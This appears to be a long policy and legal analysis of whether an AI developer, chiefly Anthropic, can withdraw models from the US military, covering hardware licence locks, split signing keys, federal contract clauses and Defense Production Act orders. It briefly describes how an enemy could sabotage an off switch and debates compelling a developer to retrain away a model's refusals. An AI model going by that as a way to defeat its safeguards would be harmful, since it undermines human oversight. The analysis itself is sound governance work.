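Petrie and colleagues propose chip enclosures that would erase a chip's secrets if someone tampered with the enclosure, and could also disable the chip permanently. They mainly aim to stop a secret billion-dollar project without state backing. They also hope to stop a state that openly tries to unlock chips in its possession, but this is harder, and making the enclosures strong enough could take several years.

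A lock can be useful even if a state could eventually break it. A ministry with 23 days left on its licence doesn't know whether breaking the lock would take a month or two years, and a failed attempt might destroy the copy. A customer that breaks a lock also can't easily claim it misread the contract. That might worry an ally or a contractor that has to keep buying from other American suppliers, but probably not a state fighting for its survival.

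### Who holds the key

A government with power over the developer can try to order it to keep renewing the licence, or to hand over the key that signs the renewals, without having to break the lock. The usual safeguard is to split the key among several parties. Petrie recommends this mainly to protect against theft, and Petrie and colleagues would let the parties range from the chip's owner to a group of states.

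If a renewal needs the agreement of k out of n keyholders, a government that wants to keep the model running has to persuade or compel k of them to agree. The model stops if at least n − k + 1 of them refuse.

| Arrangement | Keyholders needed to renew | Refusals needed to stop the model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 1 | 1 |
| Any 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| All 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Any 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |

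Suppose the three keyholders are the developer, the customer and an independent body. If any two can renew, the developer can't withdraw the model alone, because the other two can renew without it. If all three must agree, the developer can withdraw alone, but a government customer needs to compel only the other two keyholders. This protects the developer only if at least one of them is outside that government's power. The US military is unlikely to let a foreign body decide whether its models run, though a smaller country buying from an American developer might accept that.

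Nobody has built such a system for AI. The closest equivalent is shared control over the training of models, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no prototype of it. The paper also listed unsolved problems, such as what to do when a keyholder doesn't respond, which could easily happen in a war.

A developer could go further and destroy its signing key, which would make renewal impossible. This would be an extreme form of the commitment Schelling describes. Petrie treats the loss of every key as a disaster, because it would permanently disable the chips, and recommends keeping backups in several places. A court could order the developer to produce those backups. A developer that destroyed them to defeat an order would risk severe penalties and have nothing left to offer in a settlement.

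Even if the signing key is perfectly protected, the developer still has the original weights, so its government could try to order it to supply a new copy without a lock. Splitting the key protects a withdrawal best when the customer is a contractor or a foreign government, and least when the customer is the developer's own government.

### The switch as a target

An off switch gives an enemy something new to attack. The enemy could jam the links that carry renewals, destroy the computers that issue them or recruit someone inside the developer. None of these attacks requires understanding the model or getting near the machine that runs it.

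Petrie's precautions are sensible but have drawbacks. Licences that last for days give engineers time to restore contact, and satellites or couriers can deliver renewals when the normal network is down. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from a theft. These precautions add equipment and people to protect, and a longer licence weakens the developer's threat to withdraw the model.

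Splitting the key helps against theft, because a thief would have to steal k shares to forge a licence. Protection against sabotage depends on how many keyholders must agree. To stop the model, an enemy has to knock out n − k + 1 keyholders, the same number whose refusal would stop it in a dispute. A rule that makes it easier for the developer to withdraw the model therefore also makes it easier for an enemy to sabotage it. If all three keyholders must agree, for example, one successful attack is enough.

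The customer could keep a sealed emergency licence for use when it loses contact, but it could also open that licence in a dispute with the developer. Adding a 60-day emergency licence to the 30-day one would keep the model running in an isolated unit for up to 90 days, but the developer might also have to wait that long for a withdrawal to take effect.

### Whether an army would accept it

If Anthropic had built a lock into the delivered copies, it would have lost its best answer to the charge that it could disable Claude during an operation, because the charge would have been at least partly true. Courts and officials might still have distinguished a declared licence with a 30-day margin from a secret way to stop Claude during a battle.

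The Department also objects on principle. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, quote Under Secretary Michael as saying that the military's rules and policies can't be in the hands of one private company. An independent keyholder might soften this objection, but the military would still need an outsider's permission to keep using the model. Foreign governments have a similar reason to object, and some buyers of American fighter aircraft already worry about a hidden "kill switch". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the main obstacle to remote shutdown as political, because many states would refuse to give anyone that much power over them.

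A developer could make the switch easier to accept by publishing the exact conditions for using it and making renewal automatic unless an independent body found a breach. Petrie and colleagues point out that their hardware could instead guarantee a customer permanent, private use of a model while preventing the customer from copying the model or removing its safeguards. This might suit an army that fears a cut-off and a developer that mainly fears losing control of the weights, but the developer would have to give up the power to withdraw that copy.

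Whether the Department would accept any lock depends on what else it can buy. Since the dispute, it has signed agreements with other AI firms, and according to Toh and Mullins, these agreements appear to give it more control over how it uses the firms' models. A developer that insisted on an off switch would need a model good enough for the Department to accept the risk.

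## What the contract lets the developer end

A developer that can stop a model may have signed a contract that forbids this. The contract determines who may end the arrangement, on what grounds and with how much notice, and whether the developer must keep working during a dispute. In US federal contracts, most of these terms come from standard clauses that favour the government.

### The standard terms

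Federal agencies buy under a common rulebook, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Most AI models are commercial products or services, and an agency's contract for these normally includes FAR clause 52.212-4. The table shows the legal position under this clause and general contract law.

| | The government | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the contract without a reason | Yes, "for convenience", on written notice; it pays for work done and reasonable costs of stopping | No |
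| Ending it because the other side broke it | Yes, "for cause" | Only if the contract gives it that right, or if a court later agrees that the breach was serious enough |
| Stopping while a dispute is pending | Yes | Normally no |
| Changing the terms alone | No | No |

The last row gives the developer some protection. SamSearch's *FAR 52.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2026), a plain-English guide, lists changes by written agreement as one of the clause's basic rules. An agency that wants to remove a usage policy from such a contract must get the developer's signature or end the contract and buy elsewhere. Anthropic told the Washington appeals court that it had never challenged the Department's freedom to choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. The government can also choose how quickly to stop using a model, as it did when it planned to phase out Claude over six months.

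### Working through a dispute

A commercial supplier that thinks its customer has broken a contract can often stop work before the dispute is settled, but a federal contractor usually can't. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* quotes the standard disputes clause, FAR 52.233-1, which requires the contractor to "proceed diligently with performance" until the dispute is finally resolved. The Contract Disputes Act, the main statute on such disputes, lets agencies impose this duty.

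The developer begins by sending a written claim to the contracting officer, who manages the contract for the government that the developer is accusing. The officer generally has 60 days to decide the claim or name a date for a decision. The developer can then appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days, or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within a year. The developer has to keep supplying the model throughout this process.

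The duty does not cover every dispute. The clause that Trope quotes applies to disputes "arising under" the contract, a phrase that the FAR has traditionally reserved for claims that another contract clause can resolve. A claim that the government simply broke the contract may only "relate to" it. Courts have also long held that a serious enough breach by the government frees a contractor from its own obligations, so a developer could argue that a forbidden use entitled it to stop at once. That would be a large risk, because if a court later found the breach minor or unproven, the developer would be the one that had broken the contract. An agency that needs uninterrupted service can also choose an alternate version of the clause that covers both kinds of dispute.

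Trope applies these rules to Google's contract for Project Maven, under which the company built software to label objects in drone footage for the Department. More than 3,000 employees asked Google to cancel the project. The contract isn't public, but Trope thinks Google probably had no right to cancel, and that stopping would have hurt its record in a database officials consult before they award new work. Google kept working and later declined to seek the follow-on contracts. A supplier in that position can't safely leave until the contract expires, and the government can postpone that date if it holds an option to extend.

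The wording of all these clauses is changing. Since 2025 the government has been rewriting the whole FAR, and virtually all agencies have adopted interim texts, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). *FAR Class Deviation 25-21*, one of the Department of Homeland Security's interim texts, keeps clause 52.212-4 "with plain language and other edits". Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council Releases Multiple RFO Proposed Rules* lists the part on disputes among those the government now proposes to make permanent. The proposal on commercial buying followed on 18 September 2026, with comments due a month later and no date for a final rule. A developer needs to read the version in its signed contract, since the current rulebook may differ.

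### The bar on revoking a licence

The developer's usage policy normally enters a federal contract as part of its commercial licence. Agencies that buy through the General Services Administration (GSA) have typically accepted the supplier's standard licence, along with a clause that corrects any terms that conflict with federal law, as Wiley explained in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

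GSA's *552.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2026) bars a supplier from cancelling or suspending the government's rights on its own unless the contract allows it. A supplier that believes an agency has broken the licence must bring a claim and keep performing. This rule expressly covers breaches by the government, so it closes the gap in the disputes clause. GSA's *552.232-78 Commercial Supplier Agreements* (2026) repeats the rule for purchases under several other parts of the FAR.

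The GSA clause also ranks the contract's documents in case they conflict. The schedule of supplies and services, which lists what the government is buying, comes first. The rule against revocation comes second and the developer's licence fourth. A developer whose standard terms let it suspend any customer for misuse therefore loses that right when it sells under this clause. But the rule makes an exception for anything the contract allows, so a developer with enough bargaining power could try to have a right of suspension written into the schedule.

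Other paragraphs of the clause narrow the options further:

- After the award, the developer can't tighten its usage policy alone, because a change to the government's rights needs both signatures.
- If the licence allows audits, the developer may audit the agency's use at its own expense, but the remedy the clause describes for a discrepancy is a bill.
- A court can order the government to stop doing something only where a statute explicitly provides for such an order.
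- A periodic licence doesn't renew without the government's express consent, so the developer at least has a fixed date on which the old terms end.

These rules may soon matter to Anthropic again. In October 2026 GSA expanded an agreement that gives federal agencies a 40 per cent discount on their use of Claude, with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). An agency that orders on a GSA contract normally gets GSA's protection against revocation, regardless of the supplier's commercial terms.

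### "Any lawful use"

A right to act on a breach is of little use if the contract forbids almost nothing. In a memorandum on AI strategy issued on 9 January 2026, Hegseth instructed that an "any lawful use" provision go into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured", as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts. Under such a provision, the developer can object only to illegal use. It would have to prove its case against an agency whose lawyers had probably approved the operation, and the evidence might be classified.

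The memorandum instructs the Department's own officials and doesn't change contracts that companies have already signed, so the Department still needed Anthropic to agree to drop its two limits. The specific limits in OpenAI's agreement are a middle course, but a developer can enforce such limits only if the contract also provides a remedy for breaking them.

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a March 2026 draft of a standard AI clause, would have gone further than the memorandum. It would have given the government an "irrevocable" licence to use a model "for any lawful Government purpose" for the duration of the contract. A developer could not have withdrawn the model partway through, but the licence would have ended with the contract. The draft also put the clause in the schedule, the highest-ranking contract document, which would have left a developer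 little room to negotiate an exception elsewhere.

The draft barred a model from refusing work because of the developer's "discretionary policies", but it didn't require the developer to retrain the model or alter its weights. Anthropic could therefore have kept the refusals it had trained into Claude. A classifier of the kind OpenAI describes, which runs outside the model, would have had to let a request through if company policy was the only reason to block it.

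In June GSA published a milder draft and invited comments until 3 August (GSA, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the new draft narrowed the sweeping licence and required the government to give written notice, and a chance to fix the problem, before terminating for cause. The law firm Venable (2026) says the licence remained irrevocable but covered only the contract's purposes and scope of work.

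GSA issued the final clause in the autumn, effective 19 October 2026. The clause is a "class deviation", a departure from the existing rules that serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that contracting officers may also change existing contracts at their discretion, although changes to a commercial contract normally need the supplier's agreement. The final clause lets the government suspend its use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft had tied suspension to performance problems.

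Where the final clause applies, it overrides conflicting terms of service, including click-through terms, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A developer with a contract signed since October should check which purposes its licence covers. The word "irrevocable" matters less than it seemed to in the public argument, because GSA's older clause already bars a supplier from revoking a licence unilaterally.

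### Agreements outside the ordinary rules

The Department can also buy through an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible arrangement that Congress created largely to attract companies that don't usually work for the military. Such an agreement isn't legally a procurement contract, so the FAR's clauses don't apply automatically, and the Contract Disputes Act generally doesn't apply. When Anthropic announced its July 2025 agreement with the Department, it called the agreement an other transaction for prototypes.

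Here the parties write the exit terms themselves. They can let either side leave on 30 days' notice, or require the developer to continue for a year after a dispute begins. They can also copy in FAR clauses, which makes the duty to keep performing a binding term of the agreement. If the agreement doesn't cover exit, general contract law applies, and a serious breach by one side can free the other from its obligations.

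This makes an other transaction a developer's best opportunity to secure a real right of withdrawal, but the opportunity may not last. If a prototype succeeds, the Department can often award the follow-on production work without a new competition, and it may use an ordinary FAR contract to do so. The Department can also demand the January memorandum's term in negotiations, even if the memorandum's reference to contracts through which the Department "procures" AI does not strictly cover other transactions.

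### Copyright leads to money

An agency might keep running a delivered copy of the model after the developer has validly revoked the licence. If the customer were a private company, the developer could ask a court for an injunction ordering it to stop. Loading a model copies its weights into the computer's memory, and copying a protected work without permission is normally infringement.

A copyright owner cannot get an injunction against the federal government for using its work without permission. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, the owner can sue only in the Court of Federal Claims, and only for "reasonable and entire compensation". The statute treats patents in much the same way. It also covers a contractor that uses the work for the government with the government's authorisation or consent. A developer that sued a prime contractor for an injunction might therefore have only a claim for money against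 the United States.

The damages may be small. The US Navy copied 3D-viewing software from the German company Bitmanagement onto hundreds of thousands of computers, and a federal appeals court held in 2021 that this infringed copyright. The Court of Federal Claims then awarded $154,400, less than a dollar per computer, because few people had used the program. An army that used a model heavily would owe much more, but probably about as much as an ordinary licence fee.

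The developer's copyright may also be weak, because US law protects only works by human authors and a training process sets the numbers in a weights file. If a court found that the weights had no copyright, the developer would lose even the claim for money under § 1498 and would have to rely on its contract or on trade-secret law.

However, Section 1498 does not require a developer to provide a service. It protects an agency that already holds a copy of the model, but not one that relies on hosted access.

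### Weights as trade secrets

Most commercial developers keep their weights secret, and a valuable secret can qualify as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable care to protect it. Section 1498 doesn't cover trade secrets, so the law on them is less settled.

The main federal statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, lets private companies sue but exempts otherwise lawful activity by government bodies. A developer could instead argue that the government had taken its property, a claim that again leads to compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for what it takes.

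A court order to stop is more plausible if an agency threatens to give the weights to someone else. In *Megapulse v. Lewis* (1982), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., let a company seek an order to stop the Coast Guard from releasing the company's technical data, treating the case as more than a contract claim. A developer could use that decision if the Department planned to give its weights to a competitor for further training. The decision would help much less against an agency that kept running a copy it had received lawfully, since the agency would not be disclosing anything secret.

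A prime contractor is more exposed to legal action because it is a private company, and it can face a trade-secret suit and an injunction if it uses a secret beyond the limits it accepted. The contractor would argue that it was following government instructions, and the government might ask the court to refuse an injunction that could disrupt military operations. No court has decided such a case about model weights, so the developer would have a real argument but could not be confident of winning.

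### Selling through someone else

A developer that sells through a prime contractor or a cloud company has no contract with the government. It therefore can't bring its own claim under the Contract Disputes Act and has to ask the prime contractor to bring one on its behalf. The prime contractor may refuse, because the claim would be against its most important customer.

Anthropic was in this position for much of its military work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the partners whose platforms carried Claude Gov were the ones who agreed to the usage policy. If an analyst broke the policy, Anthropic's most direct complaint would have been against a partner that might not have known about the breach.

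Trope observes that commercial contracts seldom oblige a supplier to keep working during a dispute, so the developer may be able to end its licence with the prime contractor when it couldn't have ended one with the government. Prime contractors know this and usually try to pass their own obligations on to subcontractors. If the subcontract repeats the duty to keep working during a dispute, the developer has that duty but no claim against the government.

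Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives an example based on the March draft. A 200-person company sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and vouches for its AI supplier's compliance with every part of the government's clause. The company buys the AI on click-through terms that it can't negotiate, and if the supplier cut it off for breaching them, it could be liable for failing to deliver. That gives the company good reason to choose a supplier that promises not to withdraw its model.

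The final clause eased this burden. The prime contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, as Will reported, and has to pass the requirements down only to those that handle government data. A developer that delivers weights and never sees a prompt may fall outside that group. A developer that hosts the model probably falls within it, so the clause may apply most strictly to the developers best able to stop a running model.

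A similar problem arises when the agency gets the model through a cloud company. The cloud company may have promised the agency continuous service under GSA's terms, even though the developer can end the cloud company's licence. The agency's rights depend on its contract with the cloud company, which the developer may never have seen.

### A forbidden use, from day 0

Suppose a developer learns on day 0 that a military office has used its model to search Americans' location records in bulk, which the developer's usage policy forbids. The evidence is good, but it is unclear whether the use is lawful. The contract has eight months left.

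Under a direct contract on GSA's terms, the developer may write to the contracting officer at once and demand that the office stop, but it may not suspend the licence. It can withhold any new version or help that the contract doesn't require. If it files a formal claim on day 7 asking the officer to rule that the policy forbids the search, it might receive a decision on day 67. If the officer finds the search permissible, the developer has until day 157 to appeal to a board, whose ruling could easily take longer than the 83 or so days that then remain. In practice, the developer's strongest lawful step is probably to refuse a new contract in month eight.

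If the direct contract were an other transaction agreement that let the developer leave on 30 days' notice, the developer could give notice on day 0 and end the contract on day 30. A copy on the office's own machines would still run. The developer could claim for breach or infringement, but would probably get money rather than an order for the office to stop using the copy.

Under a subcontract, the developer writes to the prime contractor. Suppose the licence lets either side end it if the other fails to correct a breach within 30 days, and the subcontract contains no duty to keep performing during a dispute. If the breach is still uncorrected on day 30, the developer may revoke the licence. The prime contractor can then remove the model or ask the government for written authorisation to keep using it. With that authorisation, it can argue that § 1498 protects it from a copyright injunction.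 The developer still has the untested trade-secret claim, but may have to decide whether to sue a company through which it sells other products.

With a **hosted commercial account**, the office has signed up on the developer's ordinary online terms. Those terms allow suspension for misuse, and no federal contract terms, including GSA's clauses, override them. The developer can close the account on day 0, and the next prompt will fail. The office can complain or sue, but it won't have access to the model in the meantime.

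The result changes if the office bought the same hosted service through a GSA contract. The developer could still shut off access, but doing so would probably break the contract. The agency could then terminate for cause and claim the extra cost of buying a replacement. A developer that cared enough about the forbidden use could accept that liability and cut the office off, unless the government had a power outside the contract to order it to continue.

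## Government orders to keep supplying, or to stop

The US government can order a company to supply it even when no contract requires it. Its main power to do this is Title I of the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War with steel mills and tank factories in mind. The government can also use export controls to make a developer stop serving customers the developer wants to keep. In February 2026 the government threatened Anthropic with a Title I order, and in June it used export controls against the company.

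### What Title I allows

Section 101(a) of the act (50 U.S.C. § 4511(a)) gives the president three powers, to use when he considers it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense":

- Priority: he can require that a defence contract "shall take priority over performance under any other contract or order".
- Compelled acceptance: he can "require acceptance and performance" of such a contract by anyone he finds capable of it.
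- Allocation: he can decide who receives materials, services and facilities, and how much, "upon such conditions" as he thinks fit.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, describes priority as the act's most used power. Agencies use it regularly in defence procurement, including for software and computer services. The government has used compelled acceptance and allocation less often. It used them to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, and the Trump and Biden administrations used them to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits during the coronavirus pandemic. James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces, found that the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

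President Biden had already applied the Defense Production Act to AI. His executive order, which Trump later rescinded, used the act's information-gathering powers under Title VII to make developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. The precedent makes it harder for a developer to argue that the act doesn't cover AI, but reporting is a much lighter obligation than having to supply a model.

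Before using these powers to control how a material reaches the civilian market, the president must find under section 101(b) that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that meeting the military's needs any other way would seriously disrupt civilian supply. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) presents these findings as a condition for any use of Title I. The statute requires them only for controls on the civilian market, so an order that affected only the Department's own supply of a model probably wouldn't need them.

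### How a supplier can refuse

Under the Commerce Department's regulations implementing Title I, an agency can mark a purchase as a rated order, which the supplier must by law accept and fill ahead of its other business. The supplier can't charge more for a rated order than for a comparable ordinary one, or impose different terms. A prime contractor that receives a rated order must pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so Anthropic could receive one through Palantir without a direct contract with the purchasing agency.

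The regulations also let a supplier refuse in certain cases, which 15 C.F.R. § 700.13(c) lists.

| Ground for refusal | How an AI developer might use it |
|---|---|
| The buyer won't meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment" | The buyer rejects a usage policy that binds every other customer |
| The supplier doesn't supply the item or perform the service | The order is for a model without its usual refusals |
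| The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years | The order is for a model that only the developer's staff use |
| The buyer makes the item itself (the US government can't be refused on this ground) | A prime contractor with a comparable model of its own places the order |
| Accepting would break another Commerce Department order under the act or related laws | The developer's capacity is already committed under such an order |

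A supplier that relies on these grounds must not discriminate among customers, and all of the grounds apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". The Commerce Department, which answers to the president, can therefore remove them, but it must do so openly, and a court can then review the decision.

A supplier normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a rated order, or 10 if the order has the higher of the two priority ratings. Orders for emergency preparedness can shorten the deadline to hours.

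Wilful disobedience is a crime under section 103 of the act, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, but its executives could go to prison. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, and a company that defied the court would risk far larger penalties for contempt. The comparison of V and C should therefore treat the penalties for defiance as much greater than a $10,000 fine.

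### Serve us first

Suppose a developer hosts a model for the Department and thousands of businesses, and its servers are full. With a rated order, the Department's prompts go to the front of the queue. This is an easy case for the government because it wants an existing product on existing terms. Rozenshtein considers this authority well established. The developer can refuse a delivery date it can't meet, but it must offer the earliest date it can meet. The act also protects it from damages claims by customers it keeps waiting.

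This kind of order prevents the developer from quietly withdrawing by letting an unwelcome customer's service get slower and slower. It does little for a customer that runs a delivered copy on its own chips. It also does not change the usage policy.

### Keep serving us

Suppose the developer discovers a forbidden use and gives 30 days' notice that it is ending the contract, as the contract allows. The Department responds with a rated order for the same model on the same terms, including the usage policy. The exit clause no longer helps the developer, because the new duty to supply comes from the act, not the contract.

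The government would argue that the developer sells this model and has just shown that it can supply it. The developer might reply that a customer that has broken the usage policy is unwilling to meet the developer's established terms, but it would need proof of the breach, which it may not have if it can't see the prompts. It could also argue that section 101(a), which lets the president compel acceptance "for the purpose of assuring such priority", only puts the government ahead of other customers and can't force a company back into a relationship it has ended. That argument is reasonable, but the regulations require suppliers to accept rated orders without making this distinction.

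Rozenshtein calls compelled contracting largely untested, but the doubts he and Baker raise mainly concern products a company doesn't make. Here the company makes the product and sells it to others, so the government would probably win.

The result depends on how the developer withdraws. If it uses a new model only internally, the ground for own-use items lets it refuse a rated order for that model. Once it sells the model to a bank, it loses that ground and can't refuse the Department while serving the bank. The developer's ability to refuse new versions is therefore secure only for models it withholds from all customers, although it seemed secure under every form of deployment. A special edition such as Claude Gov is harder to classify. If the developer hasn't made one from its newest model, an order for one is close to an order for a new product.

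A developer could also stop selling a model to anyone, and then say that it no longer supplies the item. It would lose every other customer for that model, and Commerce could still direct it to accept the order.

### Serve us without your usage policy

The Department's demand for "all lawful uses" in February 2026 was most likely of this kind.

The government's best argument is that removing a contractual limit changes the terms of sale but not the product, since the model's weights and capabilities stay the same. A supplier can normally refuse an order if the buyer won't accept its established terms, but Commerce can remove that ground for refusal. The government could also rely on the president's power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he chooses.

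Anthropic's past flexibility would help the government present the company's limits as ordinary bargaining positions. *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) points out that Anthropic's terms for government already permitted some uses that it forbids to civilian customers, such as analysing lawfully collected foreign intelligence. Anthropic also said that every version of the contract it proposed would have allowed missile defence, according to *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026).

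Anthropic would reply that its restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without them. The government would then be asking for a new product, which the act doesn't clearly let it compel. The rule against discrimination also helps Anthropic. If a supplier must give rated orders the same terms as comparable ordinary ones, the natural reading is that the Department gets the standard terms, including the restrictions.

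Charlie Bullock, who had earlier analysed how the act applies to AI, thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein agreed, but thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government.

An allocation order aimed at one company's usage policy would be hard to fit within the Commerce Department's regulations, though Commerce could try to rewrite them. Under 15 C.F.R. § 700.30, the government should use allocation only when priority orders can't secure enough supply or would badly disrupt the wider economy, and it should spread the burden fairly among suppliers. The Pentagon already had copies of Claude, and its complaint was about the terms.

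An order to drop the usage policy would have changed little on the Department's machines, where Anthropic couldn't enforce the policy. The order would mainly have removed the threat of a lawsuit or a revoked licence, and the refusals trained into Claude would have remained.

### Retrain the model without its refusals

The government could remove those refusals only by ordering Anthropic to train a different version of Claude or by altering the weights itself. Of the four demands, an order to retrain raises the hardest legal questions.

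#### New products

The act defines "services" to include the development of a "critical technology item", and the government could describe retraining that way. Baker notes that the Department of Homeland Security and its disaster-relief agency, FEMA, read the act broadly. In their view, the government can make companies accept contracts for products they don't ordinarily make. The government could also argue that Anthropic has performed this service before, because it trained Claude Gov to refuse less than the ordinary model.

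Anthropic would answer that it has never trained a model to assist with mass surveillance of Americans or with fully autonomous weapons. Baker thinks the agencies' broad view goes beyond the law's text. He argues that if Congress had meant to make companies supply things they don't ordinarily make, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law".

Lee and colleagues support Anthropic's position by arguing that safety training shapes a model's behaviour throughout, so removing it produces a fundamentally different system that is harder to predict. This probably overstates the difference, since Ansari found that fairly ordinary fine-tuning can remove a model's internal controls. But even a small change can make a product that the company has chosen not to sell. Rozenshtein also thinks a retrained model looks much more like a new product than the same model on new terms does.

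#### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, US courts expect Congress to speak clearly before they accept that a law gives the executive a power of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court recently used this doctrine to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. A developer would argue that Congress in 1950 did not clearly authorise the president to decide how a private company trains an AI model.

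The government can answer the doctrine better here than in some other cases, because Congress plainly wrote the act to let presidents direct industry. The doctrine is therefore a weak defence against a demand for faster service. It becomes a stronger defence the further a demand departs from existing products, and retraining departs furthest of the four demands.

#### The First Amendment

The US Constitution limits the government's power to make people express views they reject. If training a model involves editorial choices, an order to remove its refusals might force Anthropic to express values it opposes. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far this protection extends. Commentators disagree about whether it covers training AI models.

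The government would argue that it wants a tool for analysing intelligence or controlling weapons, and that nobody would take the output as Anthropic's opinion. That argument is stronger for a classified military system than for a public chatbot. It is stronger still if the order changed only the contract, because such an order wouldn't change the model's replies.

#### The Apple iPhone cases

In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple help it get into locked iPhones. In the best-known case, Apple would have had to write new software. Rozenshtein treats these cases as the closest analogy to forced retraining. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request, finding that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer".

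The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law that helps courts carry out powers they already have. The Defense Production Act explicitly lets the president compel production, so the government would have a firmer basis against Anthropic than the FBI had against Apple. The cases still suggest that judges may balk at making a company build something that defeats its own product.

The dispute over the San Bernardino attacker's phone ended without a ruling on that point. Apple kept refusing to help, and the FBI got into the phone by exploiting existing flaws in the software. The Department can similarly get around a developer by buying another model or trying to fine-tune a copy it already holds.

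#### Getting the work done

Title I's priority power does not cover employment contracts, so even if the government ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude, the engineers who know how could resign. The government also cannot use Title I to make a company help with chemical or biological weapons unless the president, or a cabinet-level official he has designated, authorises it.

The Department would also have to trust the version it received. If Anthropic's staff made that version under threat of prison, the Department would have more reason to fear "model poisoning". It could avoid the problem by taking the weights and doing the work itself, but that would be closer to taking over part of the firm than to placing an order.

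### The threat of February 2026

At their meeting on Tuesday 24 February, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5:01 pm on Friday to accept "all lawful uses". A senior official told Albergotti that if Anthropic refused, Hegseth would invoke the Defense Production Act to make it comply, and would also label it a supply-chain risk. Albergotti thought the most likely outcome was that the Department would use the act.

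Anthropic refused, and the government instead chose the designation and a phase-out. The public record contains no Title I order against the company and no official explanation of why the government changed course.

One likely reason is that the two measures contradicted each other. Rozenshtein pointed out before the deadline that the government could hardly call Anthropic's technology a danger to its supply chain while claiming to need it badly enough to compel access. Once the Department had decided to exclude Claude, it no longer wanted a permanent supply. It also needed an order less than its threat implied, because the copies on its systems would keep running whatever Anthropic did. OpenAI's agreement on the day of the deadline gave the Department another supplier, and a Title I order would have given a court the chance to settle questions that the government might have preferred to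 leave open.

The threat did not change Anthropic's position, but it could still have influenced other developers, who had watched the government threaten a competitor with compulsion. Baker writes that sometimes "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage" to get a result. Any such influence is hard to measure, because no court case results when a company accepts the government's terms to avoid being compelled.

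Trump's threat of 27 February showed that the government was also prepared to use compulsion during the phase-out if necessary. A Title I order for six months of support on the existing terms would have had a much better legal basis than the original demand.

### Complying while suing

Bullock expected that a developer would comply with a formal order under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can sometimes be granted within days. Complying protects the company and its executives from prosecution while they challenge the government's order.

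A developer may be able to delay having to comply. If Hegseth had sent a rated order with the higher priority on 27 February, Anthropic would normally have had until 13 March to accept or reject it. Suppose that on 13 March Anthropic had rejected the order because the Department wouldn't accept its usual terms, Commerce had directed it to comply, and Anthropic had sued. If the court had then taken 17 days to rule, as the California court did on the measures of February and March, it would have ruled on 30 March. Anthropic would probably have had to comply between 13 March and the ruling.

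The regulations also let a company ask Commerce for an exception, for example because an order would cause it exceptional hardship. The company must still obey the order while its request is pending, unless Commerce agrees otherwise in writing.

A government customer can benefit from ordering a developer to keep supplying its model even if the order is unlawful. A ministry in the middle of an offensive may need the model for three weeks, and a judgment in the fourth week can't undo the work the model has already done. The developer can therefore win its case too late to withdraw the model when it would have mattered most.

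An order might suit a developer that would rather not leave. Albergotti suggested that compelling Anthropic would let the Department drop the restrictions while Anthropic saved face. The developer would keep its revenue and could tell its staff that it had no choice. A customer that expects such an order has little reason to fear the developer's threat to withdraw.

### Expiry and renewal

Most of the act's powers are temporary. In December 2025 Congress moved their expiry from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap funding law then extended them to 11 December, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026). GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the law was in force by 2 September. Later that month, Phillips's *Powerful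 Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (2026) reported experts' warnings that nobody had tested the act against the most advanced AI models.

Title I is therefore in force in early December 2026, but it lapses after 11 December unless Congress extends it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would move the main funding deadline to 19 March 2027. The August draft dealt with the act separately from funding, so a new funding date doesn't automatically extend the act.

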